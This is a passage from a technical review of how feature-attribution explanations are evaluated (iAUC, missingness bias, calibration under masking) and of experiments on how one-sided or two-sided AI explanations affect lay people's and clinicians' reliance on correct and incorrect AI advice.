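Jethani and colleagues then gave the class-dependent methods the predicted class instead, and obtained these iAUC scores:

| Method | Type | Electrocardiograms | Retinal images | Discharge summaries |
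|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | Distribution-aware | −0.068 | −1.879 | – |
| SHAP-KL | Distribution-aware | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
| FastSHAP-KL | Distribution-aware | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
| Grad-CAM | Predicted class | −0.069 | −1.988 | – |
| FastSHAP | Predicted class | −0.088 | −1.851 | −0.627 |
| LIME | Predicted class | −0.095 | −1.594 | −0.614 |
| SHAP-S | Predicted class | −0.095 | −1.623 | −0.614 |
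| SHAP | Predicted class | −0.097 | −1.598 | −0.615 |
| Integrated gradients | Predicted class | −0.128 | −1.443 | −0.635 |
| SmoothGrad | Predicted class | −0.130 | −1.718 | −0.634 |

On average, the distribution-aware methods did better on the electrocardiograms and retinal images, and slightly worse on the discharge summaries. The paper doesn't compare these scores with what guessing would achieve, which would make them easier to judge.

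On the electrocardiograms, predicting the 7.75% base rate for every patient would score about −0.273, and all ten methods beat that easily. REAL-X came first, but Grad-CAM was only 0.001 behind, with an almost identical confidence interval. Discarding contrary evidence therefore seems to have barely lowered Grad-CAM's score here. One possible reason is that a bundle branch block changes the shape of every heartbeat, so a ten-second tracing shows the same evidence many times.

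On the retinal images, assigning a probability of 20% to each of the five grades would score −1.609. Only FastSHAP-KL and integrated gradients clearly beat this. The confidence intervals for LIME, SHAP-KL, SHAP and SHAP-S include it, and the other four methods did worse. The mismatch between training and test data is a likely cause. A surrogate given very little of an image should predict roughly the training frequencies, in which "normal" is the most common grade. Those frequencies score −2.49 on the balanced test set. A ranking may therefore score badly because it leaves the surrogate's predictions close to frequencies that match the clinic but not the test set. The paper mentions no correction for this.

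On the discharge summaries, always guessing 50% scores −0.693, and the eight methods score between −0.635 and −0.614. The geometric mean of the probability assigned to the true outcome was 54.1% for the best methods and 53.0% for the worst, against 50% for guessing. The 95% intervals for LIME (−0.620 to −0.609), SHAP-S (−0.618 to −0.607) and SHAP-KL (−0.623 to −0.613) overlap. The three methods explained the same cases, so a paired comparison might still show a difference, but it would be tiny.

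Part of the reason may be that many segments say little about readmission. Huang and colleagues found this in their own work and combined the segments' predictions into one probability per patient:

(highest probability + average probability × n / c) / (1 + n / c)

Here n is the number of segments and c is a constant that sets how much the average counts. If the highest probability is 80%, the average is 40% and n equals c, the patient's risk is 60%. The formula predicted readmission 3 to 8% better than the plain average did. It gives extra weight to the segment with the highest probability before anything is highlighted.

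### Comparing matched pairs

The ten methods differ in many ways besides their treatment of classes. SHAP-S and SHAP-KL make a cleaner comparison because they use the same surrogate and sampling and differ only in how they value a subset of features. FastSHAP and FastSHAP-KL form a similar pair.

| Data | SHAP-S | SHAP-KL | FastSHAP | FastSHAP-KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrocardiograms | −0.095 | −0.073 | −0.088 | −0.075 |
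| Retinal images | −1.623 | −1.596 | −1.851 | −1.400 |
| Discharge summaries | −0.614 | −0.618 | −0.627 | −0.634 |
| CIFAR-10 | −1.461 | −1.008 | – | – |

The distribution-aware method did better in every pair except the two on text. The intervals for SHAP-S and SHAP-KL overlap on the retinal images, and the gap is large on CIFAR-10.

The approximation given earlier for two-class models would explain why SHAP-KL showed no gain on text. Under that approximation, SHAP-KL ranks features as ordinary SHAP does whenever the probability has moved towards the predicted class. On balanced data the probability starts at about 50%, so it always rises for the predicted class. The two methods should therefore choose much the same words, including the same one-sided words, so their equal scores on the summaries are not evidence that one-sided highlighting is harmless in clinical text.

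### How to measure overstatement directly

Jethani and colleagues never report how much more likely the predicted class looks from the highlights than from the full input on real patients. Their surrogate and rankings would be enough to calculate it. For each patient and cutoff, the gap is

gap = P(predicted class | top n% of features) − P(predicted class | full input)

A positive gap means that the selection overstates the predicted class. The average gap at 1, 5 and 10% would cover the cutoffs that matter to readers, and the share of patients with a gap above a threshold such as ten points would show whether some errors are large even when the average is small. Separating close calls from confident predictions would also help, since a prediction of 99% can hardly be overstated.

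The calculation needs random selections of features as a comparison group, because their average gap should be negative rather than zero. The predicted class is by definition the one that scores highest on the full input, and hiding features at random tends to pull its probability back towards the average. Predicted-class highlights with an average gap of zero would therefore still be tilted towards the predicted class compared with random selections.

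The gap is DeYoung and colleagues' sufficiency with the sign reversed, but researchers use sufficiency to reward overstatement or ignore it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reverses the sign so that higher is better, which still rewards a selection for overshooting. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) uses a normalised version that starts from

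1 − max(0, P(full input) − P(selection))

In the readmission note, the one-sided pair supports 75%, so the difference is negative, the maximum is zero and the result is a perfect 1. A selection that supported exactly 52.5%, the model's estimate, would also get a 1.

### Masked inputs that favour one class

Both iAUC and the gap depend on how a model responds when features are hidden, and hiding features can change a prediction for reasons unrelated to the evidence. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a model correctly classifies as "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan changes the prediction to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. This is missingness bias, a systematic shift towards some classes when parts of the input are missing.

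The bias can make neutral features look like evidence. Suppose that blacking out any patch of a brain scan lowers the model's predicted probability of a tumour by five percentage points. Every patch, including empty background, then appears to support a prediction of a tumour and to count against a prediction of a healthy brain.

Sridhar and colleagues measured the bias on eight medical datasets: three of images, two of exam questions and three of tabular records. They hid features at random, ranging from none to 15/16 of an image or 9/10 of the words or table entries. They then calculated the KL divergence between how often the model predicted each class on masked inputs and how often it did so on complete inputs.

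As one remedy, they trained the model further on masked inputs, much as one trains a surrogate. A bias of 0.001 to 0.027 remained on the images and about 0.006 on the tabular data. On the two sets of exam questions, which they gave to the language model Llama 3.1, the remaining bias was 0.170 and 0.152. In a task with two equally common classes, a bias of 0.17 would mean that masked inputs split about 78 to 22 between the classes. Training on masked inputs therefore does not guarantee neutrality, at least for text.

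Their own remedy, MCal, adjusts the model's raw scores z to Wz + b without changing the model. It learns the matrix W and vector b from pairs of complete and masked inputs, so that the masked input gets the prediction the model made for the complete one. A brain-scan model with four classes needs only 20 numbers for each level of masking. MCal often removed more bias than further training did, and it preserved the classifiers' accuracy. LIME and SHAP also achieved lower sufficiency on the adjusted brain-scan model, though overstating the predicted class can lower it too.

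The evaluation by Jethani and colleagues gives some idea of how much this affects iAUC. SHAP queries the original model with masked inputs and SHAP-S queries a surrogate trained on such inputs, yet their scores differ by only 0.002, 0.025 and 0.001 on the three datasets. In theory, the surrogate requires hidden features to be marked with a value that never occurs in real data. For images and tracings, however, Jethani and colleagues used zero, which is also the value of a black pixel or a flat stretch of signal.

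### Unreliable probabilities under masking

A model can also lose its calibration when features are hidden. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, split the predictive power of a set of features into three parts:

predictive power = baseline bias + information about the label − calibration error

Predictive power is how much the features raise the model's average log-likelihood compared with a fully masked input. Baseline bias is the penalty for any difference between the model's predicted probabilities on the fully masked input and the true class frequencies. If the model's probabilities are wrong for a masked input, informative features can look useless.

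The researchers measured calibration error as the average KL divergence between the actual frequencies and the model's probabilities. Across four image classifiers, with hidden regions either zeroed or blurred, the error at the worst level of masking ranged from 0.037 to 0.418. With two classes, an error of 0.418 is like a model giving a probability of 90% when the actual frequency is about 54%. On tabular data, the worst-level errors ranged from 0.012 to 0.863.

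Temperature scaling, a standard correction, divides the raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. If the scores for two classes differ by 2, the leading class has a probability of 88%, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 73%. Fitting the temperature on complete inputs doesn't reliably help with masked ones, and for one image classifier it raised the worst error from 0.262 to 0.306.

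Decker and colleagues instead fit a separate temperature for each level of masking. This method, ReCalX, cut the worst error by at least 80% for every image classifier, in one case from 0.418 to 0.013. It also changed which features looked important. In a dataset on electricity prices, removing the three features ranked highest with ReCalX and retraining the model raised its loss by 33%, compared with 24% for the top three in the original ranking.

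They also prove a limit on how far poor calibration can distort the scores for a single input. With 95% probability, the average squared error is at most twice the worst calibration error plus 4.9. But Shapley scores for a probability lie between −1 and 1, so their squared error can never exceed 4. The limit therefore excludes nothing at that level of confidence, and the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

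ReCalX sets its temperature by how much of the input is hidden, not by which features remain. Both ReCalX and a surrogate learn from random masks, so either could be well calibrated for random selections but wrong about the unusual selections that an attribution method makes. Anyone measuring the gap should therefore check calibration on the highlighted features. For example, among patients whose highlighted features give the class a probability of about 75%, the check would compare the actual rate of the class with what the surrogate could be expected to predict from the visible values. Encoding complicates this check because the choice of features may carry information that the surrogate does not use.

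### Tests that work for only one class

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, found that a masking test can work for one class but barely respond to another. They trained two types of network on four sets of signals and explained the predicted class with five attribution methods. They masked each signal in steps of 2%, up to half its length, once starting with the points ranked most important and once with those ranked least important. The degradation score is the average difference between the two resulting curves. It ranges from −1 to 1, where zero means the ranking made no difference.

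On FordB, a set of engine recordings with two classes, one combination of network, method and masking scored 0.102 overall. Baer and colleagues propose subtracting half the difference between the two classes' scores, which reduces the score to 0.014. When the classes are the same size, this adjusted score equals the score of the worse class. The better class must then have scored about 0.19, so it accounted for nearly all of the apparent success.

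Their explanation is that a network may associate the replacement value with a class. If it treats a flat signal as "no fault", flattening the signal can't weaken a prediction of "no fault", however good the ranking is.

The electrocardiogram test could have the same problem, because Jethani and colleagues replaced hidden segments with zeros and more than 92% of the tracings have no bundle branch block. An average over all patients therefore mostly reflects patients without the condition. Separate inclusion curves for patients with and without it would show whether the ranking of the ten methods holds for both groups.

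### Highlights that follow bright pixels

A ranking can pass a masking test without revealing much about the model if the useful parts of an image are also the most conspicuous ones. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested how strongly attribution follows conspicuous features. They made three training sets from 4,800 photos of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog photos and 20% of the cat photos, so it was a clue to the class. In the second, it appeared on half of the photos of each animal, and in the third, it never appeared.

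The networks trained with the clue learned to use it. Their AUROC was 0.92 on similar images but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. A method that reveals what a network has learned should therefore give the watermark far more importance in these networks than in the others.

Five attribution methods hardly distinguished networks trained with the watermark as a clue to the class from networks trained with it equally common in both classes. When a test image had a watermark, the marked area received about twice the average importance per pixel, whichever training set the network had learned from. Without a watermark, the same area received about the average. The presence of the watermark explained 45 to 67% of the variation in importance, while the difference in training explained only 2 to 3%.

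Clark and colleagues then reversed the colour encoding so that high numbers meant dark pixels. The networks performed equally well, but three of the methods, including integrated gradients in most settings, now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it. This is unsurprising for integrated gradients, which multiplies each gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline.

Brain lesions and cancer cells often stand out from the surrounding tissue, and Clark and colleagues warn that a heat map may highlight them for that reason alone. The same could be true of lesions in a retinal image. Integrated gradients ranked second on the retinal images, but its iAUC can't show whether it highlighted what the model relied on or merely the bright spots that also help to predict the disease.

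The watermark study used one type of network, default settings and no medical images. It also took the absolute value of every score, so it shows which parts of an image the methods scored as important, but not whether they scored the watermark as evidence for or against a class.

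## Experiments on showing lay readers one side or both

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested what people decide when they see highlights, and compared one-sided with two-sided highlights on the same text. Inclusion curves and masking tests instead measure what a model can infer from a highlight.

Bansal and colleagues wanted to know whether explanations help a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. Earlier studies had reported gains from explanations, but mostly with an AI far more accurate than the people it helped. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with the AI 74.6% and the AI alone 87.0%, so letting the AI decide alone would have been best. Bansal and colleagues therefore picked examples on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person.

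### One colour, two colours or both in turn

In most of their tests, people judged whether a review was positive or negative. Everyone with AI help saw a recommendation and the AI's confidence in it, and some people also saw highlights of one of these kinds:

- Explain-Top-1 highlights the words that most support the predicted class.
- Explain-Top-2 also highlights, in a second colour, the words that support the other class.
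- Adaptive works like Explain-Top-1 when the AI is confident and like Explain-Top-2 when it is not.

With only two classes, evidence for one is evidence against the other, so Explain-Top-2 is the two-colour display described earlier. In one example, the AI wrongly classified a book review as positive, with 62.7% confidence. The review opened with praise but ended negatively. A reader who saw only the praise highlighted could easily stop reading there, while the second colour drew attention to the ending.

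The pilot used 50 beer reviews, a simple linear classifier and three groups of 50 online workers. One group saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence, one also saw one-sided highlights (Explain-Top-1) and one also saw two-sided highlights (Explain-Top-2). One-sided highlights slightly raised the workers' accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Two-sided highlights had the same effects, but weaker. Over all 50 reviews, the one-sided group did better than the two-sided group, but neither differed significantly from the group without highlights.

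Both results can hold because the AI is right much more often than it is wrong. Take 50 reviews with an AI that is right on 42 and wrong on 8, as in the main study, and suppose that two readers score as follows (the scores are invented):

| Highlights | Correct when the AI is right | Correct when the AI is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 40 of 42 | 3 of 8 | 43 (86%) |
| Two-sided | 38 of 42 | 4 of 8 | 42 (84%) |

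The second reader catches more of the AI's errors but also rejects more good advice, because the second colour gives a reason for doubt even when the recommendation is correct. A display that lowers accuracy by one percentage point on the 42 reviews where the AI is right must raise it by 5.25 points on the 8 where it is wrong to keep overall accuracy the same. Overall accuracy counts all mistakes equally. The second reader follows bad advice one fewer time and rejects good advice two more times, which is better overall if following bad advice is more than twice as harmful as rejecting good advice.

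### The main study

For the main study, Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 online workers and gave them beer reviews, book reviews or questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. About 100 participants saw each display in each task. The review classifier, now a neural network, was right on 84% of the 50 reviews in each set, and LIME selected the highlights. A similar model was right on 65% of the 20 LSAT questions. Highlighting can't easily show a logical argument, so for the LSAT explanations one of the researchers wrote short arguments or adapted them from a preparation book.

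On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, they reached 89%, better than the AI's own 84%. Adding one-sided highlights gave 88%, not a significant difference (p = 0.24). On all three tasks, no explanation significantly improved accuracy over the recommendation and confidence alone. The one-sided and two-sided displays did not differ significantly either (p = 0.40, 0.42 and 0.68 on the three tasks), so the pilot's ranking of the two may have been due to chance.

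The small average differences combine opposite effects. One-sided explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and LSAT questions they lowered it when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues chart the sizes of these effects but report no significance tests for them. On book reviews, one-sided highlights instead improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of those AI errors were easy to spot, and participants learned after every review whether they had been right. One participant wrote that they followed the AI's advice for a few rounds and stopped after two wrong answers.

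Cohen and colleagues never showed the same people both a highlight and a probability in their puzzle experiment. Here, by contrast, everyone with AI help saw the AI's confidence, and one-sided explanations still made people more likely to accept wrong advice on two of the three tasks. Showing a probability therefore does not fully prevent this effect. It may reduce the effect, but measuring the reduction would require a group that saw highlights without the confidence.

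Adaptive was meant to combine the advantages of both displays. Its threshold was the AI's median confidence, about 89%, which split each set of reviews in half. In the less confident half, the AI was right on 18 reviews and wrong on 7, and in the other half it was right on 24 and wrong on 1. Showing the other side only for the less confident half lowers the break-even ratio there from 5.25 to about 2.6.

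As its designers intended, the display made people agree with the AI less often when it was unsure, but their accuracy was not significantly better than when they saw only the AI's confidence. The AI was wrong on 7 of those 25 reviews, so someone who doubts it still has to work out which recommendations to reject, and rejecting them all would get only 7 right. Adaptive also doesn't help with the AI's one confident mistake.

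In another version of Adaptive, a researcher picked one convincing phrase for each side. On the beer reviews, 53% of participants found these explanations useful, compared with 38% for LIME's, but accuracy did not rise significantly.

### How people read the highlights

Bansal and colleagues also analysed 409 participants' descriptions of how they had used the AI. Among those who mentioned using the highlights, 27% on beer reviews and 32% on book reviews said they used them to read faster, and about 17% said they used them to check the AI's reasoning. One participant looked at the highlighted words first and then "speed read the review". Someone reading this way has less chance to notice contrary evidence, unless a second colour marks it.

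Participants were least likely to rate the two-sided highlights as useful, perhaps partly because they disliked the extra reading. The study measured accuracy rather than speed, so it does not show how much longer a second colour takes to read.

### Evidence without a recommendation

All these displays show the AI's answer first. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, objects to this order because people often ignore recommendations they distrust or follow wrong ones blindly. Miller's alternative, evaluative AI, lets the user choose a hypothesis, such as a diagnosis, and then shows the evidence for and against it. It need not recommend anything. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) warns that this takes more mental effort and that people may prefer the ease of a recommendation.

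Le and colleagues asked 302 people to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age and location. The software scored each fact by its weight of evidence and showed the scores in one of three ways. The first group saw the AI's recommendation with the evidence for and against it. The second group saw the same evidence without being told which price range it referred to. The third group saw no recommendation but could look up the evidence for and against every price range.

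| | Recommendation with evidence | Evidence with the answer hidden | Evidence for every price range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 102 | 99 | 101 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 17.8% | 41.2% | 24.4% |
| Time for the whole task | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

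The Brier score is the average squared gap between someone's confidence in an answer, from 0 to 1, and the result, scored 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Someone who is 60% sure scores 0.16 if right and 0.36 if wrong. The third group's advantage over the first was small (p = 0.016, effect size r = 0.196). The drop in over-reliance, meaning agreement with the AI when it was wrong, was larger (r = 0.449). Completion times did not differ significantly.

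The second and third groups, neither of which saw a recommendation, agreed with the AI's errors equally rarely. Since the second group saw evidence for only one class, evidence for more classes does not seem to have caused that drop. Evidence for every price range did help people recognise when the AI was right. People in the second group often ignored the evidence, probably because they couldn't tell what it was evidence for.

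Le and colleagues also chose the houses so that the AI was wrong on half of them, which favors any display that discourages agreement. Compared with the recommendation, evidence for every price range cut agreement with wrong predictions by 20.6 percentage points and raised disagreement with right ones by 6.6. If people behaved the same way with a better AI, they would answer correctly more often with the recommendation once the AI was right more than about 76% of the time. The break-even point is probably lower, because someone who rejects one wrong price range can still choose another wrong one. The calculation also ignores that people might rely more on a better AI.

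In a second experiment, 95 new participants explained their answers in writing. Those who could see evidence for every price range referred to it more often than the other groups did, and some noticed that two ranges had equally strong support. But seeing both sides didn't stop them from being misled about one house. The correct answer was "high", but all the evidence favoured "medium" and strong evidence counted against "high", and everyone in that group chose "medium".

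### A test that found no benefit

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports a less encouraging result. Its 375 participants in Germany saw 20 facts about each of four individuals and estimated the probability that each individual earned more than the median income. They could earn a bonus of up to £6 for more accurate estimates. SHAP sorted the facts into evidence for and against an above-median income, and the software displayed them as bar charts with a written summary.

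| Group | Participants | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62 | 0.200 | 41.3 |
| Recommendation only | 77 | 0.173 | 41.2 |
| Evidence only | 64 | 0.185 | 56.4 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57.2 |
| Evaluative AI, with evidence on request | 91 | 0.230 | 51.7 |

Always answering 50% would score 0.25, and the model scored 0.178. The evaluative AI group had the worst average, but the differences between groups were not significant (p = 0.154). Every group with access to evidence took significantly longer than the group with only a recommendation, by 11 to 16 seconds per estimate, but people did not report a significantly higher mental workload.

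Kornowicz describes people's use of the evidence as superficial. Of the 91 people who had to click to see it, 57 opened both sides for all four individuals. When describing their reasoning, people with any kind of AI help mentioned between 1.6 and 2.0 of the 20 facts on average, compared with 3.1 for people working alone, so they may have left some of the thinking to the software.

Several design differences could explain why the two studies disagree, most likely the accuracy of the AI. Le and colleagues compared evaluative AI with a recommendation that was wrong half the time. The income model would have been right for 15 of the 20 individuals in Kornowicz's sample, so following it was a reasonable strategy.

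The number of classes also matters. With three price ranges, readers need evidence about each one to see which alternative it favors, but with only two income classes, the evidence for and against one already covers the other. Kornowicz also hid the evidence behind buttons. The group that saw the same evidence immediately had a better average (0.185 compared with 0.230), though the difference could be due to chance.

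Kornowicz chose a sample large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, but the benefit that Le and colleagues found was only about a third of a standard deviation. Kornowicz could have missed a benefit that small, particularly as each person made only four estimates, although the averages in Kornowicz's experiment differed in the opposite direction.

Both studies tested whether to show a recommendation and how to present evidence on both sides. Neither had a group that saw only the evidence for the predicted class, so they did not test whether to add the evidence against it.

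### Less evidence needed to agree

A display can change how people decide without changing their overall accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, some of them chosen to mislead. The AI's answers were right 70% of the time. One group worked alone, and three saw a recommendation, either by itself, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation.

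Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so Benk and Miller also measured how much evidence people needed before they said that a theme was present:

c = −½ [Z(hit rate) + Z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of real themes that a person reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of absent themes that they report. Z converts each rate to standard deviations above or below 50%. A lower c means the person needs less evidence to report a theme.

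People's c was 0.19 lower with a recommendation than when they worked alone, and 0.34 lower with a recommendation and an explanation. For example, suppose someone working alone reports 50% of real themes and 16% of absent ones. If c falls by 0.34 and their ability to tell the two apart stays the same, those rates become 63% and 26%. With equal numbers of real and absent themes, accuracy rises only from 67% to 69%, but false alarms rise by more than half.

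The effect persisted when people explored other interpretations with the recommendation on the screen, with c still 0.21 lower. Without a recommendation, c was close to that of people working alone. This fits the housing experiment, where hiding the recommendation reduced over-reliance whether people saw evidence for one class or all three. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation took longer, spending 48.5 seconds on each puzzle compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation.

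### Arguments written by language models

Language models can now write a fluent case for almost any answer, so a one-sided explanation may be a paragraph instead of a few highlighted words. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) varied how persuasive such explanations were. The explanations increased people's reliance on the AI's predictions, and reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. Average accuracy did not improve, and people took longer to decide.

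Cohen and colleagues found the opposite on LSAT questions. In the table, "recovery" is how often people got the right answer when the AI was wrong:

| Help | Agreement when the AI was right | Recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Predicted probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Language-model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

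These percentages imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions. People who saw only its predictions would have scored higher by copying them. Those who saw a language model's explanation scored more than 12 points higher than the AI.

Bansal and colleagues had found no such benefit from written arguments on the LSAT, although theirs were written by people. One possible reason for the difference is that readers can find the flaw in a detailed enough argument about logic by checking each step, whereas a coloured word has no steps to check. When the AI was wrong, people with the language model's explanation still got more than half of the questions wrong.

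Access to the underlying evidence may matter more than the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes a fact-checking experiment in which participants could read source documents beside the AI's verdict. About two-thirds opened every document. People relied less on the AI and felt more confident in their decisions when they used the documents. *Show me the evidence* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, adds that people reported using the documents whether or not they also had an explanation. In Kornowicz's study, about the same share of people opened everything, but doing so brought no measurable benefit. Source documents contain information that the AI may have misread, whereas SHAP bars only describe the AI's reasoning.

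These experiments varied the kind of explanation or its persuasiveness, but none compared people shown only the case for an answer with people shown the case for and against it. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* that several models could debate rival hypotheses in front of the user, but this is a position paper with no experiment.

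### Lay readers and experts

All of these tasks were suitable for people without training, and Bansal and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to experts in fields such as medical diagnosis. An experienced nurse may look for a follow-up appointment whether or not the software has highlighted it, which would make one-sided highlights less harmful. But the nurse may also have less time than a paid participant and rely on the highlights more. Online workers spent about 17 seconds on each review, and the reviews were short enough to read in full, whereas a discharge summary can be many times longer.

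Participants judging reviews also got faster feedback than clinicians do. They found out immediately whether the AI had been right, and some adjusted how much they trusted it. A clinician who accepts a low estimate of readmission risk may not learn the outcome for 30 days, if at all.

Benk and Miller write that experts are as susceptible to the shift in c as novices. Their evidence is that participants who knew more about the task were better at it but showed no difference in c. Those participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, and Benk and Miller list expert users as a subject for future work. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a study of skin diagnosis in which the effect of AI help did depend on expertise.

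Le and colleagues designed another study, on skin cancer. Its method and interview questions are in *Domain 2*, a page of supplementary material that gives no results. Participants report their experience of diagnosing skin cancer, from none to expert, and then assign probabilities to seven possible diagnoses for each of 16 images. For half the images they get a recommendation, and for the other half they choose a diagnosis and look up the evidence. The tutorial *Understanding the Web Interface of Recommendation-Driven Decision-Aid* lists evidence both for and against the recommended diagnosis, so this design also has no one-sided display to compare.

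## Experiments on clinicians who see AI explanations

Studies of whether explanations help clinicians have had mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians who used AI advice, each with at least 30 participants. Thirteen measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and made it worse in two.

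Those totals combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, and an explanation can help in one and do harm in the other. In three of the reviewed studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. A test that includes only correct advice can't detect this. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the AI's advice was correct in every case, so anything that persuaded people to follow it would have raised accuracy.

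### Right and wrong advice about skin

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested lay people and doctors separately. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 (Columbia DBMI, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*). The figures below come from the 2025 preprint. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same main results for the published version.

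The 623 lay participants judged whether photographs showed melanoma, a skin cancer, or a nevus, a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the AI was right about 10 of them. One group saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. The others saw a Grad-CAM heat map, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with having no AI:

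| Display | All photographs | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

In every row, the loss from wrong advice is 1.6 to 1.7 times the gain from right advice. The explanations therefore seem to have made people follow the AI more often without helping them tell right advice from wrong. Written explanations had the best overall result because the AI was usually right. If people responded the same way to a less accurate AI, written explanations would give better results than the bare prediction as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. This calculation treats a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally serious.

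The written explanations were one-sided by design. A classifier made the diagnosis, and Xu and colleagues then sent the photograph and the diagnosis to OpenAI's GPT-4V and asked it for the reason. The prompt for lay readers referred to the standard signs of melanoma, such as asymmetry and an irregular border, and told the model to "skip ones that do not have visual evidence". If the classifier had labelled a mole as melanoma, the text would leave out a smooth border, which counts against that diagnosis. GPT-4V also had no access to the classifier's reasoning, so its text justified the prediction but did not explain what had produced it.

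In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, and the text described how one half of the mole did not match the other. Xu and colleagues found that the signs cited in the explanations were rarely invented but often unclear or only partly present. No group read reasons both for and against the predicted diagnosis, so the experiment can't show how much of the harm came from leaving out contrary signs and how much from fluent writing.

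### Whether experience protected the doctors

The 153 primary care doctors had a harder task. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin conditions, including Lyme disease and a rare lymphoma. The AI was right in about 79% of cases. The doctors put the correct diagnosis first 11.5% of the time when working alone and about 33% of the time with the AI. They improved by 25.8 percentage points with the prediction alone and 17.7 points with a written explanation, but the difference between the two gains was not significant (p = 0.268).

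When the AI was wrong, the doctors' accuracy hardly changed with any display. Xu and colleagues conclude that clinical experience protected the doctors. In an interview with MIT, Xu said that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, whereas lay people may use the explanation to form an opinion.

This conclusion is less secure because the doctors were correct in about one case in nine without help, so they had little accuracy to lose. A doctor who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis had followed bad advice, but their score stayed the same.

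The study's measure of deference has a similar problem. It counts people as deferential if they were never right when the AI was wrong. A doctor who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would miss both of two cases where the AI was wrong 78% of the time, and would then usually count as deferential. The measure therefore mixes lack of skill with willingness to follow the AI. Xu and colleagues also gave the task to 320 medical students, and a larger share of them counted as deferential, but this could be because they knew less about skin disease.

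The doctors also rejected a lot of good advice. If they had copied the AI's answers, they would have been right about 79% of the time, more than twice as often as their first choices were. The correct diagnosis was among their three choices about 60% of the time. Some of their resistance to wrong advice may have been reluctance to follow any advice.

Seeing the AI's answer first seems to weaken that resistance. Among doctors who received written explanations, the share who counted as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's answer before giving their own. This fits Xu's account, since a doctor who sees the AI's diagnosis at the start has not yet formed one to compare it with.

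Written explanations did have one benefit for the doctors, whose confidence matched their accuracy better (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 when they worked alone). For the lay participants, written explanations weakened this match when the AI was wrong.

Clinicians' willingness to accept correct advice can change much more than their willingness to accept wrong advice. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared OpenAI's o3 working as an agent with the same model without agent abilities. Physicians distrusted correct answers 4.6% of the time with the agent and 52.9% with the non-agent version. They trusted incorrect answers 23.9% of the time with the agent and 27.4% with the non-agent version.

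### Correct statements in support of a wrong finding

A one-sided explanation can mislead even if everything in it is true. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) came close to testing this by rating the explanations separately from the AI's advice.

The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had trained in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. For each X-ray, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and it was right 70% of the time. Participants decided whether the finding was definitely present, maybe present or not present. Each participant read 80 X-rays, 20 with each of four displays: the AI's suggestion alone, with a Grad-CAM heat map, with a written explanation, or with both.

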